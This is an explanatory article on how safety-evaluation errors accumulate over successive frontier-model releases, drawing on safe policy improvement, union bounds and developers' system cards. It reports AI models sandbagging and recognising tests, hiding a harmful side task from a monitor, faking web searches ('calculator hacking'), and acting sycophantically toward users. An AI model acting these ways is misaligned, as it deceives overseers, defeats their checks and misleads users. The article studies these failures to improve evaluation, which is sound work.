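# Accumulating error in safety evaluations of successive AI model releases

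## How are new versions of a frontier model checked for safety before release?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test each new version for serious dangers before releasing it. Any of these checks can miss a danger. If every version in a long line of releases has passed its check, what is the chance that at least one of them is dangerous?

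The amount of work in a safety check varies widely. For a company's strongest model, it can involve human experts and volunteers working with the model on weapons-related tasks. For a smaller model, a few automated tests and a comparison with the stronger one may be enough.

### What a version is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, usually a neural network that takes in text and images and produces text, code or actions on a computer. In pretraining, the network learns to predict very large quantities of text and other data, and gains most of its knowledge. In post-training, the developer then trains it further to follow instructions, work through problems and refuse certain requests. Fine-tuning is the general term for further training of this kind, often on a narrow set of data. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network's parameters, which the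 developer can make at any point.

Here, a version is one frozen state of a model that a developer can evaluate and deploy, whether a checkpoint, a fine-tune or a named release. Product names do not reliably identify versions. In August 2026 OpenAI released new models named GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna while some of its products still used the July models of the same names, so the company had to distinguish them by month. It assessed the August versions again under its safety policy. Updated models under old names also got their own document in October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), whereas GPT-6.1 Terra, a new name, got OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Each developer sets its own rules for how large a change must be to require a new assessment.

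A release series consists of the versions that one developer evaluates and deploys one after another. A release decision is the choice, after a version's safety assessment, to deploy it or hold it back. Deployment may be internal or public. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship of September 2026, had to pass before staff could use it widely as a coding agent.

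### What evidence developers gather

The easiest evidence to gather comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a standard scoring method. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on common practice among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives several examples. LAB-Bench covers practical biology research tasks, and WMDP tests knowledge that is closely related to, but not the same as, what a weapon-maker would want. Developers can run benchmarks quickly and compare models on the same scale, but the results often give only a partial view of what a model can do. Once every recent model scores near the top, a benchmark no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones, and someone has to write a harder test.

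Red teaming means deliberately trying to get a model to give harmful help or behave harmfully. The attackers may be domain experts or other AI models. Red teaming by experts takes far more time than red teaming by models, but experts can follow up on a half-useful answer, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow.

Human uplift studies test more directly whether a model could help someone cause harm. The Frontier Model Forum describes one design in which novices attempt a simulation of the core steps of a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' success rates. If 10 of 50 novices succeed without the model and 20 of 50 succeed with it, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Even a realistic study can miss a real difference if it has too few participants.

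Besides testing what a model can do, developers test what it tends to do when nobody has asked for harm, for instance whether it lies about its work or gets around a restriction. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation built on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, and the model drew roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Such results are hard to interpret because a model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave better than it does elsewhere. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

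Safeguards need their own tests. The most common safeguards are the model's trained habit of refusing, automated filters that block dangerous exchanges, and monitoring of what users and models do. To test the refusals, OpenAI attacked Astra with a fixed set of prompts designed to break them, half of which came from an attacker model not used in Astra's training. It also used attackers that adapt over several turns. When one of these attackers gets *n* attempts, the model counts as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A small chance of failure per attempt therefore adds up within a single version, much as a small chance of a miss per release may add up over a series. These jailbreak tests leave out the filters that run in the actual product, so they measure only one layer of protection.

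### How a framework turns evidence into a decision

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which capabilities would be dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Nine of them set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the company must add protections, and nine state conditions under which they would halt a deployment.

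For example, under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help towards making a known threat. OpenAI then requires strong safeguards before deployment. The Critical threshold marks a qualitatively new kind of danger and requires safeguards even during development. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold can take weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company first judged that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, then ran more evaluations and designated it Critical on 1 September.

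Developers seldom run every kind of test on every version. The Frontier Model Forum describes a rough order of escalation. A developer can begin with a relative assessment, which compares the new model with one it has already assessed. If that is inconclusive, it can test for bottlenecks, which are skills that experts believe an attacker would lack, to see whether the model supplies them. If no bottleneck remains, it can simulate large parts of the attack. In practice, developers often mix these tests or run them in parallel.

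A new model can pass a relative assessment in two ways. It can be broadly weaker than a model that was safe enough without safeguards, or it can be about as strong as a model that safeguards made safe, as long as the new model gets the same safeguards.

The assessment of Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model that Anthropic released in October 2026, uses both kinds of reasoning. This account follows Anthropic's public summary of the model's system card (Anthropic, 2026). A system card is the document in which a developer reports what it did before release to understand and reduce a model's risks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. CB-2, the higher threshold, concerns the development of new ones.

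Haiku 5.5 scored about the same as or higher than Claude Sonnet 5, and below Claude Opus 5, on four automated tests related to CB-1. Anthropic ran no tests with human experts or participants in this area because the model was not at the frontier. Anthropic treated Haiku 5.5 as meeting CB-1 and deployed it with the same protections as the other two models, including automated filters that look for and block attempts to get weapons help.

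Anthropic assessed Haiku 5.5 against the CB-2 threshold by comparing it with other models. It estimated that Haiku 5.5 was less capable in this area than Opus 5 and much less capable than Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. It had already concluded that these models do not meet CB-2, so it concluded the same about Haiku 5.5. Anthropic used the same reasoning for the threshold on automating AI research, since Opus 5.5 had not crossed it and Haiku 5.5 is much less capable. It did not rely on these comparisons to assess harmful tendencies, because a weaker model can still act in ways nobody intended. Instead, it tested whether Haiku 5.5 could carry out a harmful side task during an assigned job without an automated monitor catching it. When the monitor could not read the model's reasoning, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time on one test, compared with 49% for Opus 5.5, partly because Haiku 5.5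 often declined to try.

This is a sensible way to use scarce experts, but the conclusion about CB-2 can be no more certain than the earlier conclusions about the stronger models. The ranking it depends on also has an exception. Haiku 5.5 did better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of one test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences, though Anthropic noted that it struggled to turn those predictions into new designs. Anthropic also relies on earlier conclusions when it assesses larger models. In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compared that model with Claude Fable 5, which the company had rated as a very low alignment risk, meaning the risk of harm from behaviour it did not intend. A month later, after incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, Anthropic raised its estimate of that risk from very low to low.

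### Hazards, false passes and false alarms

A hazard is a harmful tendency, or a dangerous capability without adequate safeguards, that the assessment was meant to detect. Weapons knowledge behind effective filters is therefore not a hazard. A false pass occurs when a version has a hazard but the developer judges it safe enough and deploys it. A false alarm occurs when the assessment flags a version that has no hazard.

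Haiku 5.5 could have wrongly passed its safety checks in several ways, though nothing suggests that any of them happened. Anthropic could have underestimated the model's ability. That mistake could also have affected the choice of safeguards, because Haiku 5.5 got the narrower protections used for Opus 5, while Opus 5.5 got a broader set that also limits access to some biology research. Anthropic could instead have judged the ability correctly but overestimated the filters. Or the model could have a harmful tendency that the tests missed.

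Suppose that developers assessed 100 versions and that somebody later learned the truth about each. The counts below are invented.

| | Hazard present | No hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment flags the version | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Assessment passes the version | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the probability that an assessment flags a version that has the hazard. Here it is 16 out of 20, or 80%, so the miss rate is 20%. The false-alarm rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%. If the developer deploys everything that passes, the 4 versions in the lower left cell are false passes. They are 20% of the hazardous versions but only about 5% of the 76 that passed, so the miss rate is not the share of deployed versions that are hazardous. For real releases nobody has the full table, because a missed hazard is counted as a pass until it is discovered.

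A developer can reduce one of the two errors by accepting more of the other. If it lowers the cutoff, so that a weaker result counts as a warning, it will catch more hazards but also flag more harmless versions. A false alarm can lead to a filter that the model did not need, which will turn away some biologists with legitimate questions. Anthropic accepts some of these mistaken refusals as a precaution when it treats a model as meeting CB-1.

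Sensitivity also depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out everything a model can do. A model can score badly on a weapons benchmark because it lacks the knowledge, because it refuses to answer, because the testers prompted it clumsily, or because it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. In the last three cases, an attacker who found the right approach could still get help from the model. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends that testers check whether a low score reflects a limit of the model or a refusal, and that they repeat tests with varied prompts. Seven of the twelve policies that METR compared included a commitment to elicit a model's full capabilities.

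### Who decides, and who checks

The developer runs most of the tests and usually decides whether to release the model. Its policy often doesn't make clear how it reaches that decision. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Many policies say that a company "may consider" a serious step such as a pause, and leave unclear who has the final say or a veto. Seven of the twelve scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors. The scores apply only to the documents, several of which have since changed, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its policy suggests.

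Outside evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and private groups, check some of the developer's work before release. For Astra, OpenAI published alignment evaluations by the UK institute and Apollo Research. Outside results do not always match the developer's. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, includes evaluations by the company and several outsiders, which the blogger thezvi compares in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Scores on OpenAI's own biology tests for the High threshold had fallen slightly since GPT-6 Astra, while Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found mixed results. On cybersecurity, the UK institute placed the new Astra at the frontier, but another evaluator, Irregular, found no gain over its predecessor. The blogger's best guess is that the model detected the biology tests and deliberately underperformed.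 That is possible, but the results could also differ because the tests measured different skills. Either way, a safety verdict based on only one of these evaluators would have depended on which one was chosen.

Governments have begun to intervene before release. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government had asked for time to assess its capabilities. An earlier directive had asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber abilities. The law mostly relies on developers' own frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation.

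## What does safe policy improvement guarantee when it is repeated?

The assessments described above end in a decision to deploy a model or hold it back, usually without a figure for the chance that the decision is wrong. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, has a procedure for a similar decision that lets the user set that chance in advance. The procedure, called safe policy improvement, replaces an old policy with a new one only when data show, at a stated confidence, that the new one meets a minimum level of performance. A policy here is a rule for choosing actions, such as which advertisement to show to which visitor. The term is unrelated to the written safety policies of AI companies.

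### One replacement, step by step

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), the user picks two numbers. The first is the performance floor, ρ−, which is the lowest average reward the user will accept and is often the performance of the policy already in use. The second is δ, the largest acceptable chance of ending up with a policy below that floor. The paper's experiments use δ = 0.05.

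For example, suppose a website shows each visitor one of two advertisements, A or B, and the old policy chooses by coin toss. Over 1,000 visits it showed A 500 times and got 20 clicks, and showed B 500 times and got 10. That is a click rate of 3%, which the owner takes as the floor. A proposed new policy would show A 80% of the time. It has never run, but the owner can estimate its click rate from the old records by weighting each one by the new policy's probability of showing that advertisement, divided by the old policy's. A click on A then counts 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times and a click on B counts 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times, so the estimate is (20 × 1.6 + 10 × 0.4)/1,000, or 3.6%. Statisticians call this method importance sampling.

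The new policy looks better, but with only 30 clicks its lead could be luck. The method therefore uses a lower confidence bound, which exceeds the true performance at most 5% of the time when δ = 0.05. A standard t-test gives a bound of about 2.4%, which is below the floor, so the old policy stays. If the same rates held over 10,000 visits, the bound would rise to about 3.2% and the new policy would pass.

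A program searches through a great many policies for a promising one, so errors can accumulate within a single decision. Thomas and colleagues consider two policies, both tested on all the data. If both are bad, each has a chance of up to δ of passing, and the method errs if either passes, so its error rate can reach 2δ. Picking the policy with the best lower bound and then testing it on the same data doesn't help, because the choice already favours policies that look better on those data than they are. Thomas's 2015 dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reports that this shortcut gave error rates well above the target in early experiments.

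To avoid the problem, the method uses a fifth of the records to search for one candidate and computes that candidate's lower bound from the other four fifths. If the bound reaches the floor, the method returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found" without testing the runner-up, and the user keeps the old policy.

Safe policy improvement takes more data than ordinary learning. On Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a program must drive an underpowered car up a hill, the strictest version of the method could improve the policy with 900 recorded attempts but never with 50. The dissertation also tests an advertising policy in a simulator built on data from a Fortune 20 company. The current policy had a click rate of 0.432%, and the new one had a true rate of about 0.496%. With 100,000 records, the 95% lower bound for the new policy was 0.447%, just enough to show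 that it was better.

### What δ bounds

The guarantee concerns the whole procedure, including the runs in which it returns nothing:

Pr(the method returns a policy π with ρ(π) < ρ−) ≤ δ

Here ρ(π) is the true average reward of policy π. The randomness is in the data, so if the user collected many fresh sets of records and ran the method on each, it would return a bad policy in at most 5% of the runs.

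The guarantee doesn't make a returned policy 95% likely to be good. In an extreme case from Thomas, the user sets the floor higher than any policy can reach, and the method ignores the data and returns some policy 5% of the time. In 1,000 runs it would return about 50 policies, all bad, and still meet the guarantee because it returned nothing in the other 950 or so. The share of bad policies among those returned depends on how often the search finds good candidates. Likewise, in the previous section's invented table of 100 versions, the share of deployed versions that were hazardous depended on how many had a hazard to begin with.

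A method that never returns a policy is also safe in this sense, so the guarantee is useful only if the method often finds good policies. Thomas dropped the name "high confidence policy improvement" in the dissertation because it wrongly suggested that improvement was guaranteed.

In experiments, the error rate has usually been well under the limit. Thomas and colleagues saw no bad policy pass in a small grid puzzle or in the marketing simulation, and the rate on Mountain Car was below 0.6%, against the 5% allowed. A later, related method from *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) kept its error rate at or below 5% over more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data. Each repetition was a separate decision, however, so this is the error rate of one decision, not the chance of at least one error in 2,000 successive decisions.

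### Over many rounds

Thomas and colleagues also describe a program, Daedalus, that repeats the procedure indefinitely. It keeps a list of policies that have passed the test, starting with only the original. In each round it runs the listed policy with the highest predicted performance, adds a fifth of the new records to the search data and the rest to the test data, then searches for a candidate and tests it. If the candidate passes and is predicted to outperform every policy on the list, Daedalus adds it, discards the test data and starts collecting a new set. The floor stays at the estimated performance of the original policy.

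Each round has at most a δ chance of adding a bad policy, and the chance of adding at least one grows over several rounds. The published paper mistakenly bounded this chance over *k* rounds by min{1, 2δ}. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected the bound to min{1, *k*δ}, which the dissertation already had. With δ = 0.05, the misprinted bound is 10% for any number of rounds, while the correct bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds and provides no guarantee from then on.

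The correction follows from Boole's inequality, also known as the union bound, which takes only a few lines to prove. Let B₁ be the event that round 1 adds a bad policy, B₂ the same for round 2, and so on, and let N be the number of these events that occur. N is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever any of the events occurs, so the probability that any of them occurs is at most the average value of N. But N is a sum of *k* counters, one for each round, which equal 1 if that round's event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The average of each counter is the probability of its event. Therefore

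Pr(B₁ or B₂ or … or Bₖ) ≤ Pr(B₁) + Pr(B₂) + … + Pr(Bₖ) ≤ *k*δ

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, whether or not the counters affect one another, so the proof doesn't assume that the rounds are independent. *SGM* (2025) uses the same argument for software that modifies itself only when a statistical test supports the change. Each attempt can depend on the results of earlier ones, provided that every test stays within its own error limit given everything that happened before it. The limits can also shrink over time so that their total stays below a fixed δ however long the series runs.

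If the rounds are independent, the bound is somewhat smaller. Each round avoids adding a bad policy with probability at least 1 − δ, so all *k* rounds avoid it with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵏ, and the chance of adding at least one bad policy is at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ. Thomas left open whether this bound holds for Daedalus, whose rounds are not independent because they all use the same pool of search data.

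Dependence between tests can greatly change the chance that at least one is wrong. Suppose each of 20 tests has a 5% chance of error. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 64%. If one roll of a 20-sided die decides which test is wrong, the chance is 100%. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the union bound is exact only when errors exclude one another in this way. If the errors always occur together, the chance stays at 5%.

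With δ = 0.05, the two expressions give:

| Rounds (*k*) | min{1, *k*δ}, any kind of dependence | 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ, independent rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 50% | 40% |
| 20 | 100% | 64% |
| 50 | 100% | 92% |

These limits assume the worst case, in which every candidate is unsafe (below the floor) and passes its test as often as δ allows. If only 4 of 20 candidates are unsafe, the limits fall to 20% and 19%, because a round with a safe candidate can't add an unsafe policy. A candidate far below the floor will also usually pass much less than 5% of the time, which may partly explain why the measured error rates were so low.

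A procedure can still meet the limit for each candidate and accumulate as much error as the table shows. *Many Steps into One* (2026), a paper on AI agents that learn to answer recurring queries in one step, gives the example of accepting each candidate with probability δ without evaluating it. This meets the limit for each candidate but eventually accepts a bad one. With δ = 0.05 and 50 bad candidates in a row, the chance of accepting at least one is 92%, as in the table.

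The two expressions nearly agree when the tests are much stricter. At δ = 0.001, ten rounds give 1% by the union bound and 0.996% by the formula for independent rounds. Statisticians who test many hypotheses use the same two expressions in reverse, to work out how strict each test must be for a given overall error. The version for independent tests, the Šidák correction, allows each test to be more lenient, but only very slightly, according to *Online control of the familywise error rate* (2019). Whether Daedalus's rounds count as independent therefore matters mainly once *k*δ is large.

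Thomas points out that after *k* rounds, the chance that the last one added a bad policy is still at most δ, however large *k* is. If δ is 0.05, a user on round 50 can be 95% confident of not adding a bad policy in that round, but can't be as confident that all 49 earlier rounds avoided one.

A limit on the risk of each deployment decision is easy to mistake for a limit on the risk over a whole run. In *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020) built a system for tasks such as ranking search results that considers deploying a new policy after every interaction. They say they will bound the chance of deploying a worse policy over the duration of the algorithm, but their theorem only gives a probability of at least 1 − 2δ that this doesn't happen "at any time t", which covers a single decision. The factor of 2 is correct because a deployment can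 go wrong if the estimate for either the new policy or the old one fails. With δ = 0.05, the limit is 10% for each decision, and their longest text classification runs had a million rounds. They never saw a worse policy deployed, but a simpler version without confidence bounds was also safe in all their experiments, so the results are little evidence of how much protection the guarantee added.

### Conditions for the guarantee

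The limit of δ in each round, and with it every figure in the table, rests on five conditions.

Safe policy improvement requires a defined quantity to bound. Thomas and colleagues bound average reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and every record in their data includes a reward measurement. Later work has extended the approach to other quantities. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a family of methods, called Seldonian algorithms, in which a user can require that the probability of causing harm be at most 5%, and the algorithm returns a solution only if there is enough evidence that it complies. The data must still show whether harm occurred in each case, and adding more cases doesn't help if nobody recorded the harm.

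The test data must come from the same conditions in which the policy will be used. In the advertising example, future visitors must respond to A and B as past visitors did. Thomas and colleagues warn that otherwise the guarantee is only approximate, and they note that companies commonly retrain advertising policies every day because conditions change. More data from the old conditions would tighten the bound but would not make it more correct. The dissertation leaves slowly drifting environments to future work.

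The candidate can come from any search, but it must be fixed before its test without using any of the test data. This condition is hard to maintain over many rounds because fresh test data are hard to get. For their repeated experiments, Thomas and colleagues used a variant, Daedalus2, that keeps its old test data after a policy passes. The tests get stronger as data accumulate, but earlier test results now influence which candidates come later. Thomas and colleagues expect the resulting bias to be small, but their strict guarantee covers this variant only until the first change of policy. Jagerman and colleagues' algorithm departs further from the condition because it trains each new policy on the same log it then uses to evaluate that policy, and their proof doesn't account for this.

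The bound must be exact or err on the side of caution. Thomas and colleagues compared three ways of computing a 95% lower bound on data with a heavy upper tail, which importance sampling tends to produce. In 100,000 trials, the exact method never put the bound above the true value. The t-test did so less often than the allowed 5% with small samples and approached 5% with larger ones. A bootstrap method, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, had an error rate around 5% throughout, though it was slightly above 5% in a similar comparison in the dissertation. Thomas and colleagues call procedures that use the t-test or the bootstrap "semi-safe" because they rely on a false but reasonable assumption. These procedures need far less data, and in the repeated experiments the bootstrap version gave improvements with as few as 50 records.

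Safety proofs can also be wrong. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) shows that the Soft-SPIBB algorithms are not provably safe, although their inventors had presented them that way and two later papers had repeated the claim. It also proposes modified versions of the algorithms.

Finally, returning "No Solution Found" protects the user only if the policy that stays in place is acceptable. In the advertising case, the worst outcome is that the website keeps its old click rate. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) uses the bootstrap bound to decide when a self-driving system should change its policy, and the system keeps its current policy whenever a candidate fails. Each adopted policy becomes the current one in the next round, so a bad policy that passes the test becomes the fallback.

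*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) studied 432 pools, each containing a current program and two proposed edits. Even with all 24 available checks, 25 pools had no program that passed. Keeping the current program in those pools meant keeping an unsafe one in 14 and an otherwise incorrect one in the other 11. Returning to the program that the series had started from gave a correct one in all 25. The 14 unsafe cases came from only three lines of descent, so they are not independent, but they show how one unsafe program can remain in place through several rounds of testing.

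## Does each new release add another chance of a missed hazard?

A developer that releases successive versions of a model makes a series of decisions much like those in safe policy improvement. Each time, it tests the new version and can keep the older one if the new one fails. The two settings correspond roughly as follows.

| Safe policy improvement | Release series |
|---|---|
| Candidate policy | New version |
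| Safety test on data set aside for it | Safety assessment before release |
| Performance floor, ρ− | Threshold in the company's safety framework |
| "No Solution Found", so the old policy stays | The developer holds the version back, so the models already deployed stay |
| δ, the largest acceptable chance of ending up with a bad policy | No counterpart |

A capability threshold corresponds only roughly to the floor in safe policy improvement. A developer can still deploy a version above the threshold if it adds strong enough safeguards, but safe policy improvement always rejects a policy whose lower bound is below the floor.

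Thomas and colleagues compare a lower confidence bound with the floor, which also leaves a margin for chance error in the data. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), AI companies rely on capability thresholds but often leave out the safety margin called for in regulatory documents. Without that margin, a result just under the threshold can count as a pass even if the measurement could easily be off by more than the gap.

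The older model is a fallback, like the old policy in the advertising example, but a new release often doesn't replace it, so several versions are in use at once. A developer can also change a version that failed and assess it again, which gives a hazardous version another chance to pass.

*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) studies a case between the two settings. AI agents analyse data, for instance to decide whether a drug product delivers its active substance to the body in the same way as a reference product. Developers keep changing the agent's model, prompts and tools, and any change can make the agent more likely to report an equivalence or an improvement that isn't there. A validator tests each new version, and if the new version fails, the current one stays in use.

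Suppose every proposed version is bad in this way, and each has a 5% chance of passing its test, independently of the others. The chance that at least one passes then exceeds one half after 14 updates, by the same formula as for independent rounds of policy improvement.

### The argument

Lifetime error is the probability of at least one false pass anywhere in a release series. The argument that it keeps growing has four premises:

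1. Each release is a fresh decision that can be a false pass.
2. The chance of a false pass does not shrink towards zero as the series goes on.
3. False passes do not all coincide.
4. A later release does not undo an earlier false pass.

The conclusion is that lifetime error approaches one if the series goes on long enough.

The first three premises can be combined into one condition: if there has been no false pass so far, the next release has at least a fixed chance ε > 0 of being one. The chance of *k* releases without a false pass is then at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which approaches zero as *k* grows. The releases don't have to be independent, but the condition fails if a single flaw in the tests hides the same hazard in every version, because 50 releases would then carry hardly more risk of a miss than one.

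### Can a new version have a new hazard?

A release adds a chance of a false pass only if the new version might have a hazard. Small changes can have large effects. Sun and colleagues cite a hypothesis-testing agent whose language model was changed from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Haiku 3.5. On one benchmark, the agent's false positive rate rose from 8.2% to 78%, against a target of 10%. Evaluators could have learned almost nothing about the new version by testing the old one.

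In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) examined about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They know of one significant new kind of misbehaviour from that period, which they call calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Their method takes real conversations with an earlier model and has the new model write the next reply. Applied in retrospect, it would have found calculator hacking before release. Their audit of GPT-5.4's conversations after its release found no new kind of misbehaviour.

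One new misbehaviour in four releases shows that a new version can go wrong in a new way, but it is a poor estimate of how often this happens. The sample is tiny, calculator hacking is mild compared with help in making a weapon, and the conversations came from a filtered part of ChatGPT's traffic. The same data also suggest that some releases are more likely than others to introduce a new hazard. A version that behaves almost exactly like its predecessor adds little chance of one, but between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers tracked became at least 1.5 times more or less frequent.

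Testers can't list every hazard in advance, so *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) estimates how much remains unseen. It builds on the Good–Turing estimator, which ecologists use to judge how common undiscovered species are. If testers sort 1,000 outputs by type and 20 types occur exactly once, the chance that the next output is of an unseen type is about 20/1,000, or 2%. The paper gives an upper bound on this chance that stays valid as testers collect more outputs. An unseen type may be harmless, and a bound from one version's outputs may not hold for the next version, which needs its own sample.

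### How large is the chance for each release?

The worst-case limits for repeated policy improvement assume that every candidate is bad, which is probably far too pessimistic for releases. Let π be the chance that a version has a hazard and *s* the sensitivity of its assessment. If the developer deploys everything that passes, then

Pr(false pass) = π(1 − *s*)

For the invented table of 100 versions, this gives 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which matches its four false passes.

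Lifetime error can be far below the worst case. Suppose the assessment has a sensitivity of 70%, so it misses 30% of hazardous versions. If every version were hazardous, the union bound would be 30% after one release, 90% after three and 120% after four, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%. If only 2% of versions are hazardous, the chance of a false pass is 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.6% for each release. Over 50 releases the expected number of false passes is 0.3, and if the releases are independent, lifetime error is 1 − 0.994⁵⁰, or about 26%.

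That is still a high risk if the hazard is serious, but it is a long way from certainty. At this rate, lifetime error would pass 50% only at the 116th release. All these figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on them, as the same calculation for 50 independent releases shows:

| Chance that a version has a hazard (π) | Sensitivity 30% | Sensitivity 70% | Sensitivity 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
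| 2% | 51% | 26% | 10% |
| 10% | 97% | 78% | 39% |

The formula multiplies the share of hazardous versions by the miss rate, so halving either one has the same effect. A developer can therefore reduce lifetime error by training safer models even if its tests don't improve.

In *The Price of Correlated Tests*, Pollanen (2026) uses the same product to study how a developer should choose among many candidate models. In one example, a training run has produced 500 checkpoints, of which 490 fail to meet the requirements for release, so π is 98%. It is that high because the count includes raw checkpoints, most of which no developer would put forward. The expected number of false releases is 490 times the miss rate, whether or not the checkpoints' errors are related. Likewise, the 0.3 expected false passes in 50 releases doesn't depend on the errors being independent, although the 26% chance of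 at least one does.

His example also shows why sensitivity is hard to guess. Each checkpoint must pass 12 tests, and each test misses a flawed checkpoint 30% of the time. If the tests erred independently, a flawed checkpoint would have about a 1 in 1.9 million chance of passing all 12. But a flaw that gets past one test tends to get past similar ones. With a moderate correlation between the tests, Pollanen calculates 0.4 false releases among the 490 flawed checkpoints, or roughly one in a thousand. With twice that correlation, he gets 4.3, or roughly one in a hundred. These figures are calculated from a model rather than measured in real release processes.

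### Does the chance shrink over time?

Lifetime error can stay well below 100% even if every release can be a false pass. Suppose the chance of a false pass is 5% for the first release and halves with each later one, to 2.5%, 1.25% and so on. These chances add up to less than 10% however many versions the developer releases, and by the union bound, lifetime error is no greater than their sum.

The chance of a false pass has to shrink fast enough, though. If it is 5% at the first release, 5%/2 at the second, 5%/3 at the third and so on, it approaches zero, but the sum of the chances grows without limit. If the releases are independent, lifetime error then still approaches one, because the inequality 1 − *p* ≤ e⁻ᵖ implies that the chance of no false pass is at most e raised to minus that sum, which goes to zero.

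For a company that will release a few dozen or a few hundred versions, the limit may hardly matter in practice, and the chance of an error over those releases matters more. In this example, lifetime error is about 20% after 50 releases and would take more than half a million releases to reach 50%.

Sun and colleagues tighten the test with each update so that the allowed chances of error add up to no more than 0.5% over any number of updates. In their two examples, false-positive rates reached 9.8% and 18.3% without this procedure, and at most 4.5% and 4.4% with it, against a target of 5%. They can keep tightening the test because they simulate studies in which they know the right answer, so a stricter test just needs more simulations. An AI developer can't generate extra attempts at a biological attack as easily.

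Developers learn from their mistakes, which should make them less likely to miss the same hazard again, but knowing about a hazard doesn't guarantee that the next test will measure it well. Williams and colleagues tracked calculator hacking after GPT-5.1, yet they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They think the main cause was that their test setup generated replies differently from the live product, and they say they have since fixed this. Most of their forecasts, which covered three releases, were much closer, generally within a factor of two to five.

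Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance that it appears at least once is about 10%, so the simulation would miss it about 90% of the time, even if someone checked every reply perfectly. A simulation of the same size for the next version would have the same 90% chance of missing a failure this rare. The chance of a miss would fall to about 37% with 10 million conversations and close to zero with 100 million.

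The share of hazardous versions could also rise, because a more capable model can do more damage with the same bad tendency and may acquire abilities that older tests were not designed to find. So there is reason to expect the chance of missing a hazard to fall for familiar, frequent problems, but much less reason to expect this for rare or new ones.

### Which misses can a developer undo?

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of how this happened.

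The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the deployment tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the other results and launched the update.

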